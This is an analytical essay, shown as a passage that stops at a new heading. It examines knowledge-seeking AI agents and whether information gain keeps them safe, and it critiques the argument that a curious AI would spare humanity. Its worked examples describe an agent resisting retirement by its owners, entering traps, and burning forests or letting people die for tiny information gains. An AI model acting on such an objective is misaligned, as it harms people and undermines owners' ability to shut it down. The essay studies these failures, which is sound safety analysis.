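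A knowledge agent learns nothing from an input it has faked. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot achieve by faking its inputs.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems. Their statement about the knowledge agent and the box concerns an idealized version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to act similarly. The equivalence of the reward and survival agents relies on a special case in which the agent's program is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. Their knowledge agent is also an early kind that can mistake noise for information, which Orseau later said could also be called self-delusion.

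The data-processing inequality, a standard result from information theory, strengthens the argument about the box for KL-KSA. A program in the box transforms each observation by a rule that the agent chose. Applying a known rule to an observation cannot add to what it reveals about the true hypothesis, and may destroy some of it. Once the agent understands the box, leaving its observations unchanged is therefore at least as good as any other program. Before that, a few trials of the box would be informative, which fits Ring and Orseau's claim that the agent will not use it *consistently*.

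The survival agent shows that avoiding death is not enough to keep an agent learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the survival agent is confident enough of this pattern, it never takes action 0 again, so it never finds out if the environment later becomes harmless.

Ring and Orseau also argue that the knowledge agent does not reduce to a survival agent, though their argument is about a related agent that seeks surprise. For KL-KSA, the point follows from the value formula, because the agent gains no value from an intact program unless it learns something. A survival agent would have every reason to enter a sealed cell where nothing could ever damage its program, but the knowledge-seeker would stay out for as long as it could still learn something outside.

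## When does it enter such a state anyway?

A knowledge-seeker stays out of the sealed cell because it knows the cell is sealed. If nobody has tried a door, going through it may be the only way to find out what is behind it.

### An untested door

Suppose an agent assigns probability p to a door ending its learning after one last observation, which tells it that this has happened. Otherwise, the door leads to B bits that the agent can't get anywhere else, and it can come back out. Let R be the number of bits it can still learn without opening the door. The agent has time to read everything and does not discount the future.

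Finding out which kind of door it is yields, on average, the entropy of a yes-or-no question:

H(p) = − p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

The table compares three plans, with numbers for p = 0.1, R = 20 and B = 5, where H(p) is about 0.47.

| Plan | Expected gain | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Enter now | H(p) + (1 − p)(R + B) | 22.97 |
| Never enter | R | 20 |
| Enter last | R + H(p) + (1 − p)B | 24.97 |

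The agent loses nothing by waiting, and entering last beats entering now by exactly pR, which is 2 bits here. An agent that goes through the door first risks all 20 unread bits, whereas bits it has already read count toward its total even if it never learns anything again.

Entering last also yields H(p) + (1 − p)B more bits than never entering. This is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent eventually goes through the door unless it is certain that the door is a trap. Even if there were nothing behind the door (B = 0) and the agent were 99 per cent sure that it was a trap, going through would yield 0.08 bits, and an agent with nothing else to learn would go. A larger R makes the agent wait longer before entering but doesn't stop it from entering.

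If the door is about to lock for good, the agent must either go through now or never go through. With these numbers it goes through, accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 bits. It would refuse only if p were above about 23 per cent, or if it could read more than about 50 bits elsewhere.

"Last" can also be hard to define. If the other bits arrive as 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on forever, waiting one more step always saves a tenth of the next step's yield. Going through at any given step is then slightly worse than going through one step later, but better than never going through. A finite horizon, such as the one Leike uses to define these agents, solves this problem because the agent's life then has a final step.

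The term H(p) depends on the agent's hypotheses about the door giving different chances of a collapse. If they all gave the same 10 per cent chance, the agent could not learn which hypothesis was true from whether it survived. The totals would fall to 22.5 bits for entering now and 24.5 for entering last, and with B = 0 the agent would have no reason to enter.

If death leaves no last observation, as in the model of Martin and colleagues, the agent learns about the door only if it survives. The H(p) term then falls to (1 − p) · log₂ [1 / (1 − p)], or about 0.14 bits. The totals become 22.64 bits for entering now and 24.64 bits for entering last. The gap is still 2 bits, and the agent still waits and then enters.

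Silent death, in which the agent gets no last observation, reduces what it can expect to learn more when death is unlikely. If a door carries a 1 per cent risk of death, most of the information the agent expects from testing it comes from the rare case in which it dies and observes this. Without that observation, the expected information falls from 0.081 to 0.014 bits. At a 99 per cent risk, it falls only from 0.081 to 0.066 bits. An agent with nothing else at stake is therefore more curious about a door it is almost sure will kill it than about one it is almost sure is safe.

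### Agents that look too few steps ahead

The agent counts the 2 bits saved by waiting only because it adds up its gains over its whole life. An agent with a horizon of one step compares immediate gains, and this door offers 0.47 bits. If the alternative is a laboratory that yields one bit per step, the agent reads in the laboratory first and comes to the door last, but only because the laboratory happens to yield more per step. If the alternative is an archive that yields a quarter of a bit per step for 80 steps, the agent goes through the door immediately. The archive also holds 20 bits in total, but a one-step comparison does not include R, so the agent would do the same if the archive held 20 million bits and yielded them at the same rate.

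A one-step agent finds a door most attractive when the door has even odds of being a trap, because H(p) is largest at p = ½. If the agent learns nothing from dying, the most attractive door has a 63 per cent chance of killing it.

A discounted agent gives R some weight, but less than one might expect. Suppose the five bits behind the door arrive together on the step after the agent enters, and the agent returns to the archive if it survives.

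| Discount factor | Value of the archive | Enter now | Enter last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22.97 | 24.97 |
| 0.999 | 19.23 | 22.24 | 23.81 |
| 0.99 | 13.81 | 17.11 | 16.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 6.34 | 2.50 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the archive's 20 bits count for only 2.5, and the agent goes straight through the door. At 0.99, it still enters at once, even though its effective horizon of 299 steps easily covers the 80 steps in the archive. Leaving the door until last would shrink the gains there to 45 per cent of their size, and the agent would lose more from that than from the risk to the archive.

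Sun and colleagues offer a second interpretation of these numbers, in which discounting by γ is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that something forces the agent to leave the environment. An agent with a factor of 0.99 plans as if it had only a 45 per cent chance of getting through the archive anyway. If that outside danger is real, the agent is right to hurry. If the designers chose 0.99 only to keep the mathematics finite, the agent takes a real risk to escape a danger that doesn't exist.

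### Traps that the prior hides

The p in these formulas is the agent's own estimate. Suppose a door that is about to lock is 90 per cent likely to be a trap, but the agent puts the chance at 1 per cent. The agent then expects to lose 0.2 of the 20 bits elsewhere by entering, when the true expected loss is 18 bits.

A designer can make this mistake unintentionally by choosing a standard prior. Sun and colleagues study an agent in a world with a fixed number of states, where the chance of moving to each state depends only on the present state and action. For each state and action, the agent starts with a Dirichlet prior over these chances, which works as if the agent had already seen each possible move a certain number of times. This prior gives zero probability to any move being impossible, so the agent is certain from the start that it can leave every state.

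An agent has ten states in its world and starts as if it had already seen each move once. If it falls into a state that no action leaves, then after n failures with an action it still gives the next attempt a probability of 9 / (n + 10) of getting it out, which is 9 per cent after 90 failures and 1 per cent after 890. Such an agent cannot foresee a trap, and once inside one it never becomes certain that it is trapped. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified planner approaches the ideal one as the agent learns, but they have to assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. They note that the result fails in a world split into two unconnected parts, since the agent never learns about one of them.

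Even an agent that starts with a reasonable prior can come to underestimate a risk as it gains experience. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses, that a corridor collapses on 10 per cent of crossings and that it never collapses. After 20 safe crossings, the agent gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only 11 per cent and puts the risk of collapse on the next crossing at about 1 per cent. If the corridor is dangerous, that risk is still 10 per cent.

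This is the bias described earlier, which Martin and colleagues found in AIXI and call an observation selection effect. The more real danger an agent survives, the more its belief shifts from the risky world to an otherwise identical safe one.

*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, recalls a result that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian reward-seeker follow any policy, however poor, as long as the policy yields some reward. For example, the prior might give great weight to worlds where any departure from the policy brings permanent punishment, and the agent would then never gather the evidence that it was wrong.

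A knowledge-seeking agent would be only partly stuck. If its prior made it nearly sure that every door but one led to a sealed cell, it would stay in the one safe room while there was something to learn there. Then it would try another door, because going through one at the end always teaches it something. This frees the agent if the prior was wrong, but ends its learning if the prior was right.

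### Priors that no agent can learn

A better algorithm would not solve this in general. In reinforcement learning, a prior is learnable if some algorithm's regret, averaged over the worlds in the prior, goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. A prior that contains traps is in general unlearnable. In the "Heaven or Hell" fork described earlier, an agent that has no way to tell the two actions apart beforehand chooses wrongly in half of the worlds, so its average regret does not go to zero however patient it is.

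The same thing happens with information. Suppose one of two doors leads to 20 bits and the other to a sealed cell, with even odds. The agent can choose only once and has no clue which door is which. It always learns the answer by choosing, but it gets the 20 bits only half the time. An agent told in advance which door led to the 20 bits would get them every time.

The best plan is still well defined given the prior, but computing this Bayes-optimal plan is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. This means no known method stays fast on all cases as the problem grows. Traps make even good approximations hard to compute, including in worlds without randomness.

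Some priors with traps are learnable, however, because the agent can study the danger safely first. Suppose the untested door has a window. The agent looks through it, gains the H(p) bits without any risk, and goes in only if the way is clear. Its total is R + H(p) + (1 − p)B, or 24.97 bits, which equals the best plan without a window, and it no longer needs to leave the door until last. If the agent sees a sealed cell, it has nothing more to learn by entering. A patient agent loses almost nothing by spending a few steps looking.

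Checking whether a given prior allows this, and so is learnable, is itself NP-hard. One way around the problem is to attach to each hypothesis a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still holds. Its observations may rule out some hypotheses, which can make more actions certain to be safe, and it repeats the process. Someone walking onto a frozen lake can do this by measuring the ice near the shore, where falling in would be harmless, and going farther only as the measurements rule out thin ice. The process ends when the agent has found enough safe actions to do as well as possible or when it gets stuck, and a designer can efficiently check which will happen.

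Many learning algorithms do the opposite and assume that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise. This works in worlds without traps, since an agent that overestimates an action soon tries it and corrects the estimate. In a world with traps, the agent may be unable to recover by the time it learns that it was wrong. It makes more sense for an agent to be optimistic about an action when testing it would do little harm, and pessimistic when the harm could be large.

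Another response is to restrict which environments the agent can face. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that starts with the worst possible policy and then switches to the best one loses less and less from its bad start the later it switches. An agent using Thompson sampling repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike and colleagues prove that such an agent learns any countable class of recoverable environments, under suitable conditions on the discounting. Without recoverability, they say, an agent generally either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

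### A standard that forces an agent to try everything

In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues formalize this dilemma as a theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, the value such agents achieve approaches the best possible from their current situation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and value is scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1.

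The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action leads to permanently near-maximal reward. The environment may still give maximal rewards from time to time, even infinitely often.

The theorem also needs a definition of when an event remains possible. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that no action can cause it anymore. The theorem states that under No Heaven, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

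The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot passes a red lever infinitely often but pulls it only three times. Another world could behave exactly like the true one until the fourth pull, then give the maximum reward forever. The robot never makes the fourth pull, so it perceives and does the same things in both worlds.

In the rival world, however, the best available value at the lever is 1, but the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin under the No Heaven assumption. The robot therefore keeps falling short of the best value in a computable world, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do. The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the robot must pull the lever infinitely often.

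The proof covers plans of m steps by induction on m. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it keeps reaching points where one more step would bring the jackpot in the rival world, so it must take that step infinitely often too.

If each pull has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 100 pulls is at most 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004 per cent. The robot is eventually destroyed unless it loses access to anything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of access incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that had no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. The theorem applies to any event, so if the robot keeps having chances to burn down the garden, it will eventually do so.

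Asymptotic optimality is a demanding standard because it applies no matter how unlikely the rival world is. One author wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. His caution was sensible, but it meant he could not be asymptotically optimal.

AIXI, which weighs worlds by their probability, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In the paper's example, described earlier, one action may never start giving a reward. If it does, the reward is 1, while a familiar action always gives 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, so exploring is better. After it fails at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so AIXI keeps choosing the familiar action. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given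 their result. For agents that need to keep exploring, they propose leaving the exploration to a mentor.

### BayesExp and Inq

Two of the agents the theorem covers explore by information gain. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) introduced the first, BayesExp. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero. The theorem's conclusion is slightly weaker for such agents. Either an event happens, or the share of steps in which it is accessible goes to zero.

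Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. Its chance of exploring goes to zero, but it still explores infinitely often. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t also explores infinitely often, because those probabilities add up to infinity.

According to Cohen and colleagues, both agents try everything even when there is an accessible heaven. Plausibly, they explore because they expect to learn something, not because they lack reward, and they can still have open questions when their reward is maximal.

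The knowledge-seeker's caution about traps doesn't protect BayesExp, because BayesExp maximizes information gain only over the length of each exploratory burst. In a ten-step burst with the quarter-bit archive and the untested door, its best plan is to read in the archive for eight steps, go through the door on the ninth and collect the five bits on the tenth. This plan yields an expected 6.97 bits, compared with 2.5 for staying in the archive. BayesExp therefore goes through the door with 18 bits of the archive unread, because those bits fall outside the burst.

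Inq's expeditions can be as short as one step, and it follows an expedition of that length with a probability equal to the expected information gain times a constant, up to a limit of ½. With the constant set to 1, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, and gains measured in bits, Inq would go through the untested door with probability 0.47 at any step when nothing else offered more immediate information. It is less likely to complete longer expeditions, because it decides again at each step whether to continue. For a two-step expedition the limit is 1/12 per step, so the chance of completing one is at most 1/144. These low odds delay the danger, but an agent that explores infinitely often still runs into it eventually.

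### Does the proof cover a pure knowledge-seeker?

The theorem does not apply directly to an agent that ignores reward, which has no reason to approach the best possible reward. But one could try the same proof with bits of information in place of reward. Leike and Hutter report that the knowledge-seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal by its own measure in deterministic computable worlds, so the proof's starting point looks similar.

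The proof fails for information gain because it relies on a rival world that can give maximal reward forever, which has a value of 1 whatever the agent believes. Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs, and an agent whose prior has finite entropy cannot expect to gain more than that entropy over its whole life. The agent also weighs each rival world by its probability.

Suppose a button may open a vault after some number of presses. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the button never working and 1 / [2k(k + 1)] to its working on press k. After 100 failed presses, the next press is expected to provide about 0.0014 bits of information, and after 1,000, about 0.00002. The later the agent stops pressing, the less it gives up, so the fixed shortfall that the proof needs never appears.

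Finite entropy also limits how often the agent can take a risk for a worthwhile gain. If it starts with 8 bits of uncertainty, on average it can take at most 800 steps with an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more. If each of these steps carried a 1-in-100,000 risk of destruction, their total risk would be below 1 per cent. A reward-seeker that has to try everything infinitely often has no such limit.

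Even without a promise of heaven, the agent may still destroy itself because it has nothing else to learn. Suppose each press of the button carries a 1 per cent risk of ending the agent's learning, the same under every hypothesis. Pressing is always the only action that offers more than zero bits, so the agent keeps pressing. If the button never works, the agent almost certainly ends its own learning within 1,000 presses, just like the robot at the lever.

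Sun and colleagues prove something similar for their simplified planner. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, then with probability 1 it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Its expected gain from trying an action falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times it has tried that action, so the gain never reaches zero. The assumption that every state stays reachable rules out traps among the states the agent tracks, but not damage to things outside its model. If an action has a fixed chance of breaking something the model leaves out, the agent eventually breaks it.

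The outcome for a pure knowledge-seeker therefore depends on R. If an agent with a million steps to live has a coin of unknown bias as well as the dangerous button, flipping the coin for the rest of its life would teach it about 9.4 bits. Pressing the button now would carry an expected loss of about 0.09 bits for a gain of 0.0014 bits, so the agent flips the coin and presses the button only at the end of its life.

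## Which catastrophes does information gain ignore?

A knowledge-seeking agent hesitates before a trap because the trap could reduce the information it gains. It has no reason to avoid a catastrophe that leaves its information gain unchanged, even if people lose a great deal.

### Equal beliefs, equal value

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a distant star has a planet. It starts with even odds, and one night at a telescope gives it an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time. The telescope needs electricity, which the agent can get from solar panels or by burning a nearby forest. The agent has studied the forest so thoroughly that its remaining hypotheses agree about everything it could observe there, including how the trees would burn.

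With either source of power, the agent is equally likely to end the night 90 per cent sure that there is a planet or 90 per cent sure that there isn't, so both plans have an expected information gain of 0.53 bits.

This holds generally because one can write the value of a plan in terms of beliefs alone. Expected gains add up over time, so a plan's total is the average divergence of the agent's final beliefs w′ from its present beliefs w:

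V(π, h) = Σ P(w′ | h, π) · KL(w′ ‖ w)

The sum runs over all the final beliefs the plan might lead to, and P is the probability the agent's mixture gives to each. Any two plans open to the agent start from the same w. If they also lead to the same final beliefs with the same probabilities, their sums are identical. The formula gives the forest no weight, though even a tiny weight would settle the choice between two otherwise equal plans.

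A different measure of information would not help. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) gives two minimum requirements for any such measure. An experiment whose data look the same under every hypothesis must score zero. And if someone could use the data from experiment E, plus random numbers, to simulate the data from experiment F without knowing which hypothesis is true, then E must score at least as high as F. Statisticians call E "sufficient" for F in this case. Two plans that lead to the same distribution of final beliefs are sufficient for each other, so they score equally on every valid measure.

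In 1956, Lindley proposed the measure that knowledge-seekers use, for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Ginebra compares experiments as if they all cost the same, but adds that anyone choosing between them in practice has to weigh information against cost, which a knowledge-seeker does not do.

An agent that maximizes information doesn't necessarily serve everyone, even though information can help people with different goals. The statistician David Blackwell proved that if experiment E is sufficient for experiment F, then E is at least as good as F for every later decision, whatever the decision-maker wants. But his theorem only covers decisions whose loss depends on what is true and what one decides. Ginebra points out that it excludes cases where the experiment carries a loss of its own or where its outcome matters in itself.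 It therefore doesn't cover someone who wants the forest to survive the night.

### Harms that leave the agent's beliefs alone

The agent loses no information gain when it destroys something it already knows fully, even if that thing is unpredictable. *Predictability, complexity and learning*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, describes a simulated chain of a billion spins, which are like tiny magnets that point up or down, with the same coupling between all neighbors. The sequence stays random forever, but only the latest spin helps to predict the next one, and there is nothing more to learn from longer stretches of the chain. A meadow could be like this. Its flowers might come up in different places every spring, according to odds that the agent knows, and the agent could then pave it over without losing any information gain.

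The agent is also indifferent to losing one of two sources of the same evidence. Suppose two lakes contain the same kinds of fish, and studying either lake would answer the same eight yes-or-no questions. If one lake is drained, the agent can still learn all 8 bits from the other, but the families who fished the drained lake lose their living.

An agent loses less information when a source is destroyed if other sources can partly replace it. If observing each of several lakes gives an independent answer to the same question, and each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, the first answer is worth 0.53 bits, the second adds 0.21 and the third adds 0.12. The more lakes there are, the less the agent loses when one dries up.

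Other harms never affect the agent's beliefs. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* writes the objective as mutual information, so a harm counts only if it affects what the sensors will show and the hypotheses predict different results. If the agent pumps waste into a sealed cave that it can never inspect, the animals inside die without affecting any sensor.

A harm can also yield no information gain even though a sensor records it. Suppose a camera overlooks a village, and every hypothesis says the lights in the windows flicker at random, with the same probabilities. When the villagers die, the camera records dark windows night after night. Every hypothesis assigns this the same low probability, so none gains weight over the others and the agent learns nothing.

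Information gain ignores a catastrophe that every hypothesis predicts with the same probability, because the agent is trying to learn what kind of environment it is in, not what has happened there. If every hypothesis gives a ship a 10 per cent chance of sinking in a storm, the news that it sank gives the agent zero bits of information about its environment, even though the news matters greatly to the crew's families.

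An agent with a finite horizon also ignores harms that come after that horizon. For example, if barrels of waste start to leak a year after its last step, the leak affects none of the percepts it counts.

Suffering can leave an agent's evidence unchanged even when the agent knows all about the suffering. Suppose a horse is hauling a telescope up a mountain, and the agent can either let the horse drink on the way or make it go thirsty. If the telescope arrives at the same hour either way, and the agent already knows how thirst affects horses, both plans provide the same amount of information.

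If the agent isn't sure whether the horse is suffering, it has a reason to find out. With even odds, a reliable answer provides 1 bit of information, whether the horse is comfortable or in agony. Once the agent has the answer, it has no reason to fetch water. Permanently keeping a million horses suffering like this would be a value-only catastrophe, even though nothing would be destroyed.

### What a source is worth before and after recording

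An unread archive is a middle case, because the agent loses some information if it burns. The loss is what the agent could still learn with the archive minus what it could still learn without it. If the archive would provide 20 bits of information, but letters kept elsewhere would provide 14 of those bits, the agent loses 6 bits in the fire. This assumes that the agent has time to read everything.

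The agent gives the archive's 6 bits no extra weight for being unique, so it lets the archive burn if fighting the fire would make it miss 7 bits somewhere else.

As the agent reads the pages that exist nowhere else, the information that a fire would keep it from gaining falls from 6 bits to 0, at which point it knows the archive fully. A safe copy that the agent will be able to read later has the same effect, even before the agent reads it.

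The agent can also keep a summary instead of a full copy. A "sufficient statistic" is a summary that, as Ginebra notes, carries as much information about the hypotheses as the data themselves. For 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. Storing it takes about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 for the full sequence, which the agent can then discard without losing information about the bias.

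Whether a summary is good enough depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. If the agent also considers that one flip might influence the next, the number of heads is not enough, because the order of the flips matters too. An agent that considers every computable world therefore has more reason to keep originals than an agent with a short list of hypotheses.

If an unstudied species dies out, the agent loses only what it could not have learned from the species' relatives, from fossils or from preserved tissue. A species with many close relatives may therefore be worth very little to the agent.

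In *What to preserve*, the economist Martin Weitzman measures diversity by how dissimilar species are. He observes that people who appeal to diversity to save the whooping crane often really mean that the crane is beautiful, majestic or inspiring. An information-gain objective omits these qualities, which Weitzman considers important but distinct from diversity. He allows that an actual conservation plan might include them as separate benefits.

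The agent's protection of a species is also less durable than Weitzman's measure would suggest. A whooping crane remains just as different from other birds after biologists have studied it, but an agent with a full record of the crane loses no information if the species dies out. The agent therefore has a reason to delay the extinction only until its record is complete. If conservationists fully documented a valley to persuade a knowledge-seeking agent of its worth, they would remove the agent's only reason to spare it.

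### How a tie becomes a preference

So far, the agent has been indifferent between using solar panels and burning the forest. Now suppose the fire would provide slightly more power, which would cool the telescope's detector a little better and make its answer right 90.3 per cent of the time instead of 90. Burning the forest is then worth about 0.54 bits and using the solar panels about 0.53, so the agent burns the forest to gain about 0.01 bits more.

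This is roughly what the agent would expect to gain from checking a fact it is already 99.9 per cent sure of. People would usually call such a difference negligible, but an agent that maximizes information gain counts every difference, however small.

An agent that only approximates the best plan is no safer. If its plans may fall short of the best value by up to 0.1 bits, a margin of the kind that Leike and Hutter allow, then either source of power is acceptable, and its choice depends on details of the program that nobody chose for their effect on forests. Such an agent might burn the forest even if sparing it would gain it 0.05 bits more information.

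Small differences in information gain can favor either sparing the forest or clearing it. The agent spares the forest for as long as smoke from burning it would dim the view of the star. But the agent learns nothing from a standing forest it already fully knows, and while it has open questions about anything else, it might use the wood for energy and the land as space for instruments. The better it is at turning materials into instruments, the more often it will gain more information by clearing the forest.

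### Harmless retirement

The agent makes the opposite error when a change is harmless to people but leaves it with nothing to learn. Suppose its owners retire it while it still has 8 bits to read. They move it to a greenhouse that it knows completely, where it is safe and can water the plants indefinitely. Nobody loses anything of value, but the amount the agent can still learn falls permanently from 8 bits to 0. The greenhouse is therefore a learning trap, like the cell behind door A in the hallway.

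In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said it was an advantage that the agent gives no value to traps. For the same reason, the agent refuses the greenhouse, which scores zero, as a falling anvil would. It would burn the forest for 0.01 bits if the only alternative were retirement.

The owners could reduce the agent's resistance to retirement by giving it information. If a daily newspaper delivered to the greenhouse supplied six of the eight bits, the agent would lose only two bits by retiring. If the newspaper supplied all eight in time, or if the agent had already read them, it would lose nothing and would not object. Its resistance depends on how many questions it still has open, so the owners can't use that resistance to judge whether retirement would hurt anyone.

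### Which harms does the agent guard against?

Suppose an agent has 100 bits left to learn. It can learn 70 of them only through its telescope, 10 only from an unread archive and 20 with other instruments. It has finished studying a species of frog, it has nothing more to learn from people, and its instruments run without human help.

| Harm | Cost to the agent | When the agent stops guarding against it |
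|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the agent | 100 bits | When it has nothing left to learn |
| Loss of the telescope | 70 bits | When another instrument can do the same work |
| Loss of the unread archive | 10 bits | When it has a safe copy |
| Extinction of the frog | 0 bits | It stopped when it finished its study |
| Mass death with the instruments intact | 0 bits | It has no reason to start |

If the agent had to choose, it would let the archive burn to save the telescope. It would also save the archive even if that meant letting any number of people die.

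The last row depends on the assumptions about people. If the telescope needed technicians, the agent could lose up to 70 bits if they died, so it would protect them, but only until it had machines to replace them. It would also have a reason to protect people it could still learn from. In either case, the agent would consider only the information it would lose, not how many people die or how they die.

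### A world that is never fully known

One objection to all these examples is that nobody ever catalogues a real forest completely. Trees grow, insects evolve and storms open new clearings, and an agent that considers every computable world will always have some hypotheses that predict different observations. Burning the forest would therefore always deprive the agent of some information. On this view, the agent is exactly indifferent to the fire only in toy examples, and a sufficiently rich world is safe from a knowledge-seeker because there is always more to learn from it.

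An agent that seeks only information gain would rarely be exactly indifferent to whether a whole forest burns. But the forest is safe only if the agent expects to learn more by leaving it standing than by burning it, and the more the agent learns about the forest, the less it has left to learn from it.

Bialek and colleagues calculated that if a source follows fixed rules with K unknown parameters, N observations teach an observer about (K/2) · log₂ N bits in total, once N is large. Suppose a forest has 1,000 unknown parameters and the agent has already observed it a million times. Another million observations would provide 500 more bits, which supports the objection, but the next 1,000 would provide only about 0.7 bits. Once the agent has made about 72 million observations, if it has time for only 1,000 more, the forest can teach it less than 0.01 bits. It would then burn the forest if doing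 so let it learn 0.01 bits more from a night at the telescope.

Richer sources keep providing information for longer. When the unknown rule can't be described by a finite list of parameters, as with a smooth curve of arbitrary shape, the total information gained can grow as a power of N, the number of observations. Bialek and colleagues think such cases may be crucial in real-world learning, and they see hints that language is one. If the total grew as the square root of N, the next 1,000 observations would provide 0.5 bits after the first million, and the next 1,000 would still provide 0.05 bits after the first 100 million.

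In all these cases, the amount learned per observation falls toward zero as long as the underlying rules stay the same. Bialek and colleagues call a closely related result a "law of diminishing returns" and report a senior colleague's comment that it is an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert. A knowledge-seeker would follow this advice, because it moves on whenever it can learn more elsewhere. It then values the forest it left only for what it might learn on a return visit, or because it could use the wood as fuel.

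Rules that keep changing may give an agent more to learn, unless the changes follow odds it already knows and are therefore only noise to it. When the changes are still an open question, the agent can gain information from them, but a prior with finite entropy limits the total.

The objection also does not show that the agent needs the whole forest. Suppose a thousandth of the forest allows a million observations and all of it allows a billion. By the logarithmic formula, an agent starting from scratch would get two-thirds as much information from the small plot as from the whole forest. If the agent had a good use for the wood, it might fence off the plot and burn the rest.

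Even if a source of information never runs out, the agent has a reason only to keep it observable, not to keep it in good condition. A forest dying of drought may teach the agent more than a healthy one it has watched for years, and the agent might set a fire just to see what happened. An agent that found the horse endlessly interesting could keep studying its thirst and have no reason to give it water. A richer world doesn't help the animals in the sealed cave either, because no sensor will ever reach them.

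## Would a curious AI spare people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a curious AI would be safe because it would find people interesting. That April, he told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted by techyes). In July he presented his new AI company, xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity".

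Musk gave his fullest version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to see where humanity goes. He called Mars "kind of boring" next to Earth because it is a bunch of rocks. Eliminating people, he said, would free enough resources for only a few more robots or solar cells, and "you would then lose the information associated with humanity". He acknowledged that this might not work, saying "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties."

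Musk's other recent statements rely less on curiosity. At the launch of xAI's chatbot Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good for people, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time and that the risk from AI was "not zero" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). In a podcast released on December 1, 2026, he praised a different goal for AI, maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole (虎嗅网, 2026, *马斯克最新访谈*, an edited Chinese translation). An AI with that goal would have a reason to respect people even if it found them uninteresting.

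Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote *Planning to Be Surprised*, held a related view earlier. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they did not understand life and civilization. In the long run, he expected them to be much more interested in other AIs and to emigrate to space, where there is far more sunlight. According to the episode description for Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he still argues that AI scientists would want to protect life, though other AIs would interest them more. Schmidhuber therefore does not expect the lasting fascination with people that Musk's argument requires.

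### The argument in four premises

Neither man sets the argument out formally, but to show that an agent maximizing information gain would keep people alive and free, it would need something like this:

1. Humanity holds a lot of information that the AI has not yet learned.
2. No other use of the same matter and energy would teach the AI more.
3. Keeping people alive and free is the best way to obtain the information.
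4. The information never runs out.

If all four were true, killing or confining people would permanently reduce what the agent could learn, so the agent would avoid doing so for the same reason it avoids the sealed cell.

### How much is left to learn about people?

The premise that people hold information the AI hasn't learned is the easiest to accept, but how much they hold depends on what the AI already knows. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of what people have recorded. Musk made this point himself in the December interview, when he said it was no surprise that AI now converses better than most people, because it learned from everything people have said. He also compared many people to minor characters in video games, who have only a few lines of dialogue. If he is right about them, an AI that already knows what they would say has little to learn from talking to them.

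Another of his remarks in that interview fits badly with the argument. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), he guessed that aliens have not contacted us because they find our civilization too primitive, like travelers who take one look at an island of chimpanzees and sail on. Schmidhuber has a possible answer, which is that people created the AI but not the aliens, so the AI can study its own origins in us.

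What a curious AI would preserve also depends on which facts about people it has yet to learn. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander imagines that the most complex thing about us is how our fingerprints form, while our food culture follows simply from a few taste receptors. A curious AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. The example is a joke, but it illustrates how such an AI would protect people only in the respects that still puzzled it, which may not be the ones people care about.

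### Could the AI learn more by using Earth for something else?

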